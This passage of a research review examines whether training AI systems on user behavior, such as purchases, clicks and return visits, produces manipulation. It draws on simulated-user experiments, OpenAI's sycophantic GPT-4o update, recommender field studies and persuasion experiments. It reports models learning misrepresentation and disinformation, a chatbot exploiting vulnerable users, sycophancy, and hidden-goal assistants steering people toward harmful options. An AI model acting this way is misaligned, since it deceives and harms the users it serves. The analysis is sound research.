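| Sales: Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 6.3 points | Misrepresentation 5.7% |
| Sales: Llama, text feedback | 5.9 points | Misrepresentation 14.0% |
| Elections: Llama, text feedback | 4.9 points | Disinformation 26.2%, populism 8.5% |
| Elections: Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 2.4 points | Disinformation 22.3%, populism 12.5% |
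| Social media: Qwen, text feedback | 7.5 points | Disinformation 188.6%, unsafe encouragement 16.3% |

Matching the figures correctly doesn't reverse the conclusion, and it makes the result for election disinformation slightly worse. The "increase in sales" means that the audience chose the trained model's pitch 56.3% of the time instead of 50%. Everyone had to buy one of the two products, so the experiment can't show whether the pitches would increase sales overall. The 14.0% rise in misrepresentation amounts to about three more flagged pitches in 1,024.

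Differences this small could easily be noise. El and Zou ran the GPT-4o check three times, which shows how consistent the check is but not how much the results would vary if they retrained the models. They also compare the trained models only with untrained ones, so some of the increases may come from the extra training itself and not from what the audience wanted. Qwen's sales pitches give some reason to suspect this, because misrepresentation rose from 0.91% to 1.43% after rejection fine-tuning even though the audience hardly preferred the new pitches (a gain of 0.08 points). Training the same model on randomly chosen pitches would help separate the two explanations.

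The pattern was also weaker with a different audience. When El and Zou replaced the film characters with profiles listing age, sex, education, income and whether the person lived in a city, the flagged rate rose in 13 of 20 comparisons. Misrepresentation and populism still increased in every comparison, but unsafe encouragement fell in three of four, and election disinformation was unchanged on average.

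El and Zou tested one result on people. Participants compared product descriptions that Llama wrote before and after training with text feedback, and chose the one that would make them more likely to buy. They chose the trained model's description in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), very close to the 55.9% in the simulation. The margin of error would be about three percentage points either way if the choices were independent, but it is probably wider because each person made up to 25 choices. The test is decent evidence that what appeals to the simulated audience also appeals to people. However, participants didn't spend any money, and the test doesn't show that people prefer the misleading descriptions to the honest ones.

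### What simulated users leave out

Simulation lets researchers study harms that they could not ethically test on real patients or gamblers. It also takes little computing time, with all of El and Zou's main experiments running in about 75 hours on a single graphics processor. How well the results apply to real people depends on whether simulated users respond to influence as real people do.

Models are usually trained to simulate users by predicting what a real user wrote next. *MIMESIS* (2026) warns that this imitation can reproduce the wording but miss the state of mind behind it. The paper describes a newer simulator that reasons privately about what the user thinks before it writes. In *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead reward a simulator for messages that a judge model can't distinguish from the real user's.

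Both are improvements, but realistic messages aren't enough for studying manipulation. A simulator can write like a man trying to stop gambling without responding to temptation as he would. To check for this difference, researchers would have to compare how simulated and real people change after the same influence, not just how they write.

Simulated users may be easier or harder to influence than real people. They may be too easy to fool because they have no friends to consult and never discover, for example, that a ticket doesn't exist. El and Zou note that real people can draw on outside knowledge and penalize invented claims. They also acknowledge that a simulated audience may like a text only because it resembles the audience model's own writing. But simulated users don't get lonely or form habits over months, so they may be immune to some of the influence that matters most in companion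 chatbots.

Williams and colleagues argue that their conclusion holds as long as a few real users respond like the simulated ones. This is a reasonable defense of the claim that targeting can happen, but it doesn't establish how often it would happen in a real product, and they don't claim it does.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o added a reward based on thumbs-up ratings from real users. Users' behavior also influenced OpenAI's later decision about which version to release.

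OpenAI says it reviews each candidate with automatic evaluations, hands-on testing by its staff, safety tests and a small A/B test. The A/B test looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down rates, preferences between paired answers, and usage patterns. The update did well on the automatic evaluations, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it, but some expert testers said it felt slightly off. None of the launch tests measured sycophancy, and the company released the update because of the positive signals from users.

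Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) give more detail in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the *New York Times*. Engineers had made many candidate versions, and one called HH won the A/B test. According to four employees, users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for the chatbot's tone objected that HH was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate the user, but OpenAI gave more weight to the metrics.

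OpenAI thus used return visits to help choose the model, as in the outer-loop selection that Krueger and colleagues studied, but no public account describes OpenAI using them as a training reward. We also can't tell how much they influenced the choice, because the stated preferences favored the same version.

The cause of the sycophancy is also uncertain, because several things changed at once. OpenAI blames a combination of changes, while Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company's teams found they had given too much weight to conversations that users liked. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, an OpenAI model designer said that the update had also launched with a system message (standing instructions to the model) that had unintended effects.

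OpenAI finished releasing HH on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it had noticed the problem and changed the standing instructions, and on Monday it began returning to the previous version, which took about a day. That version, known internally as GG, had the problem too. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had described the last couple of updates, including GG, as too sycophantic.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including three who died. We can't tell from these cases what the thumbs-up reward did, because HH was live for only a few days, so most of the cases probably involve other versions, and some of the people might have become ill anyway.

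OpenAI had relied on users' judgments before HH. *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (2025), Low's repost of a *Wall Street Journal* report by Sam Schechner and colleagues, describes a method that staff called "local user preference optimization." ChatGPT showed users pairs of answers millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained GPT-4o on their choices. People who worked on the model said that early versions trained heavily this way showed little improvement in science or reasoning. But daily use rose by what one of them called a "wow" bump. Some employees had warned that overusing these signals could make the model unsafe.

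If that account is right, training on approval also produced a large gain on the behavioral measure. For a general chatbot, rewards based on approval and rewards based on behavior may therefore often favor the same answers.

OpenAI has changed its process since then. It promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch checks, to let behavioral problems block a release even when A/B results look good, and to give more weight to hands-on testing. The *Journal* report adds that the company adjusted its training to keep user feedback from having too much influence. Its next major model, GPT-5, released in August 2025, was less agreeable. Many users disliked the colder tone, and OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. In early 2026 it announced that it would retire GPT-4o on February 13. Fortune (2026) reported that 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still used the model every day.

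Companies still have commercial reasons to watch user behavior. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) rejects time spent and clicks as measures of success, but says the company looks at whether people return daily, weekly or monthly. In October 2025, after the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, one of the company's goals was to raise daily active users 5% by the end of the year. In December, Altman asked employees to make "better use of user signals."

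### Newer experiments and a missing comparison

Developers who train on clicks have also raised concerns about truthfulness. *PushGen* (2025), which describes a system that writes push notifications about videos, found that clicks depend heavily on a few eye-catching details, such as an idol's name or a specific number. The developers explored reinforcement learning and related methods but didn't adopt them, because a model rewarded for clicks could learn to insert such details whether or not they matched the video. The system instead imitates good examples and uses a reward model to choose among the results. The paper doesn't measure how many false details the reward would have caused.

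Cursor's developers trained their coding agent on live user responses anyway, and ran into the broken commands and needless questions described earlier. Daily Dose of DS (2026) relays their counterargument that a model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas real users trying to get work done notice and complain. ZenML's *reinforcement learning for code generation and agent based development tools* describes a related idea from the same company, a reward model that takes into account what the programmer did after a suggestion. Such a reward model might allow much more training before the policy learns to exploit it.

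This argument works well for code, where failures are visible, and for HH, whose flattery was so blatant that users mocked it within days. It works much less well for the chatbot that encouraged only 2% of its users, because the users it harmed, such as gamblers who were happy to be encouraged, gave it high ratings and didn't report a problem.

The other experiments of 2026 don't isolate the effect of behavioral rewards either. Baidu's work on search ads comes closest, but its developers only added quality rewards to the conversion reward and never trained a version on people's approval instead of conversions. The Javo sales agent had filters and instructions against pressure tactics throughout.

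No published experiment appears to have trained the same model on the same task with an approval reward in one version and a behavioral reward in the other. The action-advice and therapy settings in Williams and colleagues' study differ in whether the user's actions affect the reward, but they also differ in the user's situation, the length of the conversation and the model that supplied the ratings, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the reward. The claim that behavioral rewards favor manipulation more strongly than approval rewards do is therefore based on the reasoning about incentives, not on a direct test.

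Researchers could easily run a first test with El and Zou's setup, since each training run would take only an hour or two. They could train one model on which product the audience would buy and another on which description it considers more helpful, then count the false claims each model makes. Repeating both with an audience that can see the product's true specifications would show whether the audience's information matters more than the kind of reward, as it did in the headphone example. These results would still depend on simulated users, with all their weaknesses. A convincing test would need a real shop to train one assistant on customers' ratings and another on their purchases, then ask the customers a month later whether they were glad they had bought the product.

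## Evidence from recommender systems

Social media and video sites have trained their recommender systems on users' behavior for more than a decade. Critics say these systems show people things they don't want, change people's attitudes, and learn to change people in ways that increase engagement. Field experiments support limited versions of the first two claims. The evidence for the third still comes from simulations.

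### How ranking works

A feed has far more posts available than anyone could read. For each candidate post, a model trained on past behavior predicts how likely the user is to like it, reply, share it, click on it and so on. Many systems also predict how long the user will watch or linger. The system multiplies each prediction by a weight, adds up the results, and puts the posts with the highest totals at the top:

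score = sum over actions of weight × P(action).

X (2026) gives this formula in the notes to the code of its "For You" feed. The notes list 15 actions, including opening a photo and following the author. Blocking, muting and reporting have negative weights. The score plays the role of a language model's reward model, but the system uses it to sort existing posts, not to train a model that writes new ones. Most of the actions are behavior, although a user who presses "not interested" is judging the post.

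The notes don't include the weights. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an independent blog post about a later version of the code, the weights are 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply and −234 for a report. The table applies these weights to two posts with invented probabilities.

| Predicted action | Weight | Photo of a dog | Angry post about immigration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 10% | 4% |
| Reply | 5 | 0.2% | 2% |
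| Report | −234 | 0.001% | 0.01% |
| Score | | 0.058 | 0.097 |

The angry post ranks higher because people are more likely to argue with it, even though fewer would like it. It would fall below the dog post if its predicted chance of a report rose above about 27 in 100,000. The weights apply to predictions for one user, not to counts, so many people were wrong to conclude that one report cancels 468 likes. The weight on reports is large partly because reports are rare.

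Companies change these weights often, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us* points out. In the formula Twitter published in 2023, a reply counted as much as 27 retweets and a like counted half as much as a retweet, according to CSMaP's *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*. A reply therefore counted as much as 54 likes, compared with 10 in the later code.

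Nobody has a reliable way to choose the weights in a ranking formula. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarizes a workshop with 18 participants from seven large platforms and other institutions. Platforms want weights that maximize long-term retention, meaning that users keep coming back. But testing a set of weights takes a large, long experiment, so companies can try only a few, and correlations in their logs are biased because heavy users differ from light ones in many ways. In practice, the formula scores immediate actions, companies use experiments of one or two weeks to decide which changes to launch, and teams have goals measured over six to twelve months. A single feed can therefore have behavioral rewards over several time horizons.

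Ranking by predicted engagement increases use. When researchers and Meta gave some users a mostly chronological feed in 2020, time spent fell by about 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months. Twitter had kept a group of users on a chronological feed since 2016, and they saw about 38% fewer posts a day.

### Do people get what they say they want?

People can spend more time on a feed without liking what it selects. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports a study of this difference on Twitter in February 2023, with 806 US participants. Each participant installed a browser extension that collected the top ten tweets from their ranked feed without showing them to the participant. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts each participant followed. Participants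 then read all the tweets in random order and answered questions about each, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

The table shows how the ranked feed differed from the chronological one, in standard deviations (a measure of how much the answers varied among chronological tweets).

| Participants' answers | Difference in the ranked feed |
|---|---|
| Wants to see tweets like this: all tweets | +0.06 |
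| Wants to see tweets like this: political tweets | −0.18 |
| Author expresses anger | +0.47 |
| Reader feels angry | +0.27 |
| Reader feels happy | +0.12 |
| Tweet is partisan | +0.24 |
| Tweet is hostile to the author's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about their own political opponents | −0.17 |

Overall, participants preferred the tweets that the algorithm picked, but only very slightly. If the answers followed a bell curve, a random tweet from the ranked feed would beat a random chronological one about 52% of the time overall, and about 45% of the time for political tweets. Twitter's own tests had found that the ranked feed made people spend more time on the site, so for political tweets, the ranked feed did better on the behavioral measure but worse on people's stated preferences.

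Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the same tweets. They scored each tweet 1, 0 or −1 according to whether the participant wanted more like it, was indifferent, or did not, and kept the ten with the highest scores. This feed contained less anger, partisanship and hostility than Twitter's, and it made readers happier.

However, almost all the reduction in partisanship came from dropping tweets by the reader's political opponents. Hostility toward the reader's own side fell, while hostility toward the other side stayed about the same. An approval reward thus had its own bias, because people approved of attacks on their opponents more readily than attacks on their own side. Breaking ties in favor of less hostile tweets, instead of at random, greatly reduced hostility without adding more content from the reader's side.

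The comparison with stated preferences was exploratory, and the feed based on those preferences drew on only about 20 tweets per person, half of which Twitter's algorithm had already picked. With millions of posts available, such a feed might include polite opponents whom people would be glad to read. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. The algorithm also influences the chronological feed, since people follow accounts that it has shown them.

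### Surveys and quality scores

Platforms can't ask people about every post, so they ask a sample of users questions such as whether a post was worth their time, and train a model to predict everyone else's answers. Cunningham and colleagues report that five of the seven platforms at the workshop did this. The predictions are poor. One platform gave a typical correlation of 0.2 between predicted and real answers, so the model explains about 4% of the variation. The wording of the question also matters. People readily agree that a post was "worth your time", so that question hardly separates good posts from very good ones.

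Platforms also score posts for quality, using paid raters or models that detect things like clickbait. Participants often found that low-quality posts got more engagement. Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg wrote in 2018 that people engage more with posts that come close to breaking the rules "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content."

The best evidence about these scores comes from long tests. Facebook removed many of the quality terms from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month, these users were more active by most measures, with about 0.4% more posts viewed. After two years, they were less active than other users. YouTube found something similar when it demoted "trashy" videos. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had risen above that of a comparison group.

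If Facebook had stopped its test after a month, it would have concluded that quality scores reduce engagement. The result fits the earlier headline example, in which a longer horizon removed the incentive for clickbait. However, even a two-year test that measured only activity wouldn't detect a feed that people regret using but can't give up.

The evidence that surveys improve retention is weaker. Several platforms told the workshop that at least one of their survey models was correlated with long-term retention, but others did not, and Cunningham and colleagues know of no clear public evidence. Surveys do seem to change what people see. In a 15-day Facebook test in 2020, ranking political posts partly by predicted "worth your time" answers cut views of misinformation by 12%. Facebook later trained a model on clicks on the small X that hides a post. Using this model in the ranking raised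 "worth your time" answers by 3.3% and reduced viral inflammatory posts by 8% to 10%. Only a few percent of users use most such controls, so these models learn from a small and perhaps unusual group.

### Do feeds change attitudes?

The largest experiments, which academics ran with Meta during the 2020 US election, found almost no effect on political attitudes. One of them moved Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), a summary from IDDP at George Washington University, reports that these users saw more political content and more untrustworthy content on both platforms, and less uncivil content on Facebook. Their political attitudes and their hostility toward the other party did not detectably change. In another experiment, Nyhan and colleagues cut posts from like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377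 Facebook users (*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, 2023). None of the eight attitude measures changed, including extremism and belief in false claims.

Later experiments targeted hostile posts more directly and did find effects. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024, published in *Science* in 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used a browser extension to rearrange the X feeds of 1,256 people before the 2024 election. A language model flagged political posts that had at least four of eight features, such as support for partisan violence or opposition to bipartisanship. For a week, the extension moved flagged posts down for some participants and added more of them for others, while control groups saw their normal feeds.

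Participants rated their warmth toward the other party from 0 to 100. Those shown fewer hostile posts gave ratings 2.1 points higher than the control group, and those shown more gave ratings 2.5 points lower. The changes in anger and sadness were larger while people were scrolling but had disappeared by the final survey. Only about a quarter of participants noticed any effect of the extension on their feed, so it is unlikely that most were guessing what the researchers wanted to hear. Engagement did not change significantly.

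*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a longer test, with 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X over six months around the same election. The test compared the normal ranking with five alternatives that, for example, raised compassionate or well-reasoned posts or added news from reliable sources. On average, the alternatives reduced an index of hostility between the parties by 0.027 standard deviations. They also reduced the gap between people's warmth toward their own party and toward the other by 1.5 points out of 100, partly because people felt cooler toward their own party.

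Time spent fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit but rose by 0.32 on X, which suggests X's normal ranking wasn't maximizing time spent. On average, people rated their experience slightly worse. Adding news, one of the two alternatives that clearly reduced hostility, also produced the largest drop in these ratings. Well-being, news knowledge and support for partisan violence did not change.

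The effects are small, and with ten main outcomes, one result just below the usual 5% threshold would be weak evidence by itself. But all five alternatives moved hostility in the same direction, and the size of the effect is similar to what Piccardi and colleagues found. Together the two studies are good evidence that which posts people see affects how they feel about their opponents. They don't show that ranking by engagement makes people more hostile than a chronological feed would, because both compared an ordinary ranking with one that researchers had designed.

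*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) compared X's own ranking with its chronological feed. In the summer of 2023, the researchers randomly assigned 4,965 US users to one or the other for about seven weeks. About a quarter of participants had already been using the chronological feed. Switching the algorithm on for these users raised their engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and made their views on policy and current events more conservative by 0.12 standard deviations. For example, the share who disliked Ukraine's president rose from 33% to 41%. Hostility between the parties did not change. Switching the algorithm off for people who were used to it had no detectable effect on their views.

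### What short experiments can miss

Gauthier and colleagues explain this asymmetry by arguing that people keep following accounts they found through the algorithm. X's ranking showed more conservative posts and more posts by political activists. People who were new to it began to follow conservative activists, and those accounts would have stayed in their feeds if they had gone back to the chronological setting. If that also happens on Facebook, the 2020 experiment mostly measured the effect of removing the algorithm after years of use. The explanation is plausible but not certain. People who had chosen the chronological feed may respond differently from other users, and X's effect appeared mainly among Republicans and independents.

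The experiments also changed only the participants' feeds. Their friends still used the ordinary feed, and politicians, journalists and influencers kept writing posts that would do well in it. If engagement ranking makes people write angrier posts, those posts appear in the chronological feed too, so comparing the two feeds doesn't measure that effect.

Statistical power is a further problem. In Cunningham and colleagues' summary, ranking changes typically move broad attitudes by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. An experiment that compares two groups' answers to a final survey needs about 6,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 standard deviations, and about 21,500 for a difference of 0.027. Asking people the same questions beforehand reduces these numbers, but rarely by enough to make small studies informative.

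Averages can also hide large effects on a few people. If a feed changed 2% of its users by half a standard deviation and had no effect on anyone else, the average would move by 0.01 standard deviations, which none of these experiments could have detected. Williams and colleagues' chatbot, which learned to exploit a minority of that size, would pass such a test.

The ordinary Facebook feed already included quality scores, so the 2020 experiments compared a chronological feed with one ranked by a mix of engagement and quality. They provide little evidence about the effects of rewarding engagement alone.

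### Do feeds learn to change people?

A feed can change people as a side effect of showing them what they are likely to click on. Training creates an incentive to manipulate them only if it favors the change because changed users bring in more reward. Polarization alone isn't evidence of such an incentive. Dean and Morgenstern point to models of opinion in which a population splits into two camps even when everyone sees the same content.

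Simulations show that the incentive can take effect. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, built simulated users whose tastes drift toward whatever they expect to see more of. Users with certain tastes choose less randomly, so a recommender can get more engagement from them. They trained one recommender to maximize engagement at the next step and another to maximize it over a longer horizon. The table shows how the items users chose score under three sets of preferences.

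| Preferences used to score the items | Short-sighted recommender | Long-horizon recommender |
|---|---|---|
| The users' preferences at each moment (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 |
| The users' preferences at the start | 1.99 | −0.08 |
| The preferences users would have developed with a random feed | 2.01 | −1.09 |

The long-horizon recommender got 31% more engagement by shifting users' tastes toward one region. Judged by the users' original preferences, the items they ended up choosing had no value. The short-sighted recommender shifted tastes in the same direction, but less. Both results fit the formal model of changing preferences, in which a system that counts people's satisfaction at each moment can gain by making them easier to satisfy.

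Evans and Kasirzadeh studied a political version, which they call user tampering. *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (Sparr, 2022) describes their experiment, which used Q-learning, a basic reinforcement learning method that estimates the total future reward of each action. The simulated users became more polarized after seeing opposing views, as some real Twitter users had in a 2018 study, and the recommender learned to exploit this.

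An invented example shows how that can increase total clicks. Suppose a user clicks on 30% of posts from their own side and 5% of posts from the other side, but after one infuriating post from the other side they click on 40% of posts from their own. Showing the infuriating post loses 0.25 expected clicks at first, so a recommender that considers only the next click would never show it. But it gains 0.1 expected clicks at every later step, so the total is higher from the fourth step on, and over ten steps it rises from 3 clicks to 3.65.

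Both simulations assume that people have the weakness the recommender exploits. Carroll and colleagues say that they chose their setup so that a long-horizon system would act on its incentive, and that this may not happen in real settings. Researchers can't learn from a simulation whether angry people really click more, or for how long. Sparr's simulation explicitly rewards recommenders for moving users' beliefs, which is closer to propaganda than to a side effect of engagement. He says it isn't meant to prove that such tampering happens now.

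There is no comparable evidence from deployed systems. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had measured how much manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice, and the later field experiments don't measure it either. YouTube and Meta, among others, have worked on recommenders that use reinforcement learning, so the incentive to manipulate users' preferences probably exists in some real products. We don't know whether any of those recommenders have learned to do this.

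Gauthier and colleagues' result comes closest, because X's algorithm changed which accounts people followed, which continued to affect what they saw. The notes to X's 2026 code list following a post's author among the actions whose probability is predicted, so a ranking like this can favor a post for its lasting effect on the user's feed. But the 2023 algorithm may have promoted conservative activists because it correctly predicted that people would react to their posts at once, rather than because their new followers would be more engaged later. Gauthier and colleagues note that the effects may also depend on what a platform's owner wants. To separate these explanations, a company would have to randomly assign users to recommenders with short or long horizons, then measure their tastes on the same neutral set of posts.

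### From choosing posts to writing them

The gap between what people react to and what they want should carry over to language models, because it comes from people rather than from how feeds are sorted. X's formula implies that a model trained to get replies will probably learn to provoke people. The long tests at Facebook and YouTube also suggest that a chatbot company should wait months before trusting a gain in engagement. The stated-preference feed suggests that asking users what they want may not solve the problem, since they may ask for a model that takes their side.

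The finding that feeds have small effects on attitudes applies less well to chatbots. A feed mixes many authors, who often contradict each other, and the experiments measured broad feelings about politics. A chatbot trained to sell headphones needs to change one decision, and it can answer the customer's objections as they come up. That could make it more effective than a feed, though customers may also be more suspicious of a chatbot they know belongs to a shop than of a friend's post.

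A recommender is also limited to posts that people have written, so it can promote a false claim but can't invent one. On social media, people do the inventing, by watching what does well and producing more of it. In 2019 Facebook found that people outside the United States, mainly in Kosovo and Macedonia, ran many of the most popular pages for groups such as African Americans and Christians, and that they mostly reposted copied material that had already drawn high engagement. Training a language model on behavior creates a single system that both writes content and selects for what does well. The feed experiments couldn't measure the effect of combining the two, because people kept writing posts for the ordinary algorithm throughout.

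## Evidence from persuasion experiments

A behavioral reward can teach a system to manipulate people only if some of the system's possible outputs would change what people do. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) suggests that reinforcement learning could find methods of persuasion that a system's own developers don't understand, much as it has produced programs that play Go better than the people who trained them. In experiments so far, systems have changed people's choices, sometimes by a lot, but mainly through the more ordinary methods of selective information and direct requests. The effect depends heavily on whether the person is already talking to the system about the decision.

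### An adversary trained on human choices

*Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, 2020) trained a system to steer people and rewarded it only for their behavior. The researchers first fitted a neural network to records of people playing a simple game, to predict a player's next choice. They then trained a reinforcement learning system, the adversary, against this simulated player, rewarding it whenever the player behaved as they wanted. Finally, the adversary played against real people. Like a reward model, the simulated player replaced real people during training, because they are too slow to take part in hundreds of thousands of training steps.

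In the first game, a person chooses between two squares 100 times and earns a cent for each smiley face. Before each choice, the adversary decides which squares will pay, and it must give each square exactly 25 payouts. Its goal is to make the person prefer one square, the target. The 157 players chose the target 70% of the time, compared with 50% if they had no preference. The adversary assigned payouts to the target when the person was likely to pick it, and used up the other square's payouts when the person was unlikely to pick that square. The results people saw were accurate, but they formed a mistaken preference because the adversary controlled which results they saw.

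The second game showed 350 shapes, one at a time. The player had to press a key for the common shape and not press it for the rare one, which made up a tenth of the shapes. The adversary could only change the order, and it couldn't see how the player was doing. It moved more of the rare shapes toward the end, when people were more likely to make mistakes. The average number of errors rose from 9.5 with a random order to 11.7 with the adversary's order.

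In the third game, which is about trust, an investor receives 20 units in each of ten rounds and sends any share to a trustee. The experimenters triple that amount, and the trustee decides how much to send back. An adversary rewarded for its own income played the trustee. It repaid generously at first, cut its repayments once people had begun to trust it, and repaid nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than a trustee that played at random. This is a small real-life example of a system that accepts a loss now because changing a person's behavior brings it a larger gain later.

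The adversary needed an accurate model of the person. An adversary trained against a standard learning algorithm got that algorithm to choose the target square 73% of the time, but got the simulated human to choose it only 58% of the time. If a company trains an AI on simulated users who respond differently from its customers, the AI would probably also learn tricks that work poorly on the customers. The experiments show that people's learning is predictable enough to exploit, but they don't show that a system could steer an important decision, because the players had only cents at stake and very few options.

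### Training chatbots to change opinions

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults each discussed one of 707 political issues with a chatbot that tried to change their minds. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The effect is the difference in final agreement between these participants and a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

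For one of the training methods, the researchers trained a reward model, a version of GPT-4o, on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change the person's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the system sent the one with the largest predicted change. The reward was therefore predicted attitude change, like the opinion question that Barnes proposed in 2021, and not approval or an action outside the survey. As in Chai's system, the reward model only selected among replies, and the chatbot did not learn from it.

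| Change to the chatbot | Gain in persuasion, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Choosing replies by predicted attitude change, open models | 2.32 |
| Choosing replies by predicted attitude change, commercial models | 0.63 |
| Imitating the most persuasive earlier conversations | 0.26 (could be chance) |
| Ten times as much computing power in the original training | 1.59 |
| Using information about the person | 0.43 |
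| An instruction to use facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 2.29 |

These gains are modest compared with the 9.4 points by which the average chatbot in the experiments moved opinions. The reward model increased the persuasive effect of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, from about 6 points to 9, level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. This matters because almost anyone can run a model that small.

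Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that training and prompting matter more for persuasion than a model's size. For commercial models, though, the reward model added less than the estimated gain from ten times as much computing power. Their conclusion relies partly on a 3.5-point gap in persuasiveness between two versions of GPT-4o thought to be the same size. OpenAI trained those versions differently, and outsiders can't inspect that training, so they can't tell from the gap which kind of training made the later version more persuasive.

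Telling users apart was far more useful to Williams and colleagues' chatbot, which learned to exploit particular users, because its simulated users wanted opposite responses. The political chatbots used details such as age, party and initial opinion to argue for a fixed position, so personal information gave them only a small gain.

### More claims, less accuracy

The persuasive chatbots worked mainly by making many factual claims, and accuracy usually fell as persuasion rose. Choosing replies with the reward model lowered the open models' share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. The instruction to use facts had a much larger effect on the March 2025 version of GPT-4o. With that instruction, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% with other instructions. The researchers estimated that a chatbot combining the most persuasive options would move opinions by 15.9 points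 and make 22.1 claims per conversation, 29.7% of them inaccurate. That is between six and seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about one for the average chatbot.

However, false claims don't seem to be what persuades people. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made slightly more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Across all conditions, inaccurate claims didn't add to persuasion after controlling for the total number of claims. A plausible explanation is that a chatbot pushed to supply more facts runs out of accurate ones. A reward for changing minds would then increase inaccuracy as a side effect, because the reward would rise with the number of claims, with no penalty for false ones.

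Later experiments also suggest that volume matters. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared chatbots with several groups of people, including 56 elite debaters who had chosen the issues and prepared for them. The chatbots moved opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The chatbots wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited a chatbot to human length and speed, it made about 12 claims per conversation instead of 37 and was no more persuasive than debaters who had received extra coaching.

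Whether this is manipulation is unclear. Participants could read every argument, and facts and evidence are usually signs of honest persuasion. But 37 claims in a 14-minute conversation is one every 23 seconds, too fast to check. Whether participants felt their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). Jones and Bergen note that there may be no clear line between rational persuasion and manipulation when someone uses facts selectively. An approval reward wouldn't solve this problem, because inaccurate claims were as strongly associated as accurate ones with participants feeling they had learned a lot.

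### Assistants with a hidden goal

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studied assistants that appear to be on the user's side, as a shop's assistant may, rather than arguing openly for a position as political chatbots do. The researchers assigned 233 participants to either financial decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy, or emotional ones, such as how to handle a conflict with a close friend. Each scenario had one good option and three harmful ones. A harmful tracker might not exist, might cost more than the budget or might need a subscription. Participants rated the options, talked with an assistant for at least ten turns, and rated the options again.

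All the assistants were GPT-4o with different instructions. The neutral assistant was told to help the user. The manipulative assistant had a hidden target among the harmful options and was told it would earn 100 points if the user chose the target, 50 for another harmful option and none for the good one. A third assistant had the same goal plus a list of manipulation tactics from psychology.

| Outcome | Neutral | Hidden goal | Hidden goal and tactics |
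|---|---|---|---|
| Financial: switched to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Financial: switched to the good option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Emotional: switched to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional: switched to the good option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

The abstract gives slightly different figures for switches to a harmful financial option (35.8% with the neutral assistant and 62.3% with a hidden goal), but the conclusion is the same. Giving the model a list of tactics made little difference, so a hidden goal alone was apparently enough. In the emotional scenarios, 86.4% of participants found the assistant with a hidden goal helpful, compared with 87.1% for the neutral one. In the financial scenarios, 86.8% found the assistant with a hidden goal helpful, compared with 97.5% for the neutral one. Helpfulness ratings would therefore have given a company little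 warning, especially about the emotional advice.

The points in this experiment existed only in the prompt, and no training took place. The results therefore show what GPT-4o could do when given a harmful goal, not whether a model trained on a reward would learn such behavior on its own. The choices were also hypothetical. Participants chose unbranded products for an imaginary user with a set budget, so they probably had less reason to resist bad advice than people spending their own money.

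*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) studied a more realistic choice. The researchers asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to pick a book from a catalog of 5,495, and participants expected to receive the book they picked. The researchers chose a fifth of the books at random to be "sponsored", so a sponsored book was no more likely than any other to suit the reader.

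| How participants shopped | Chose a sponsored book |
|---|---|
| Search, with sponsored books at the top | 22.4% |
| Chatbot that showed sponsored books first but described all books neutrally | 26.8% |
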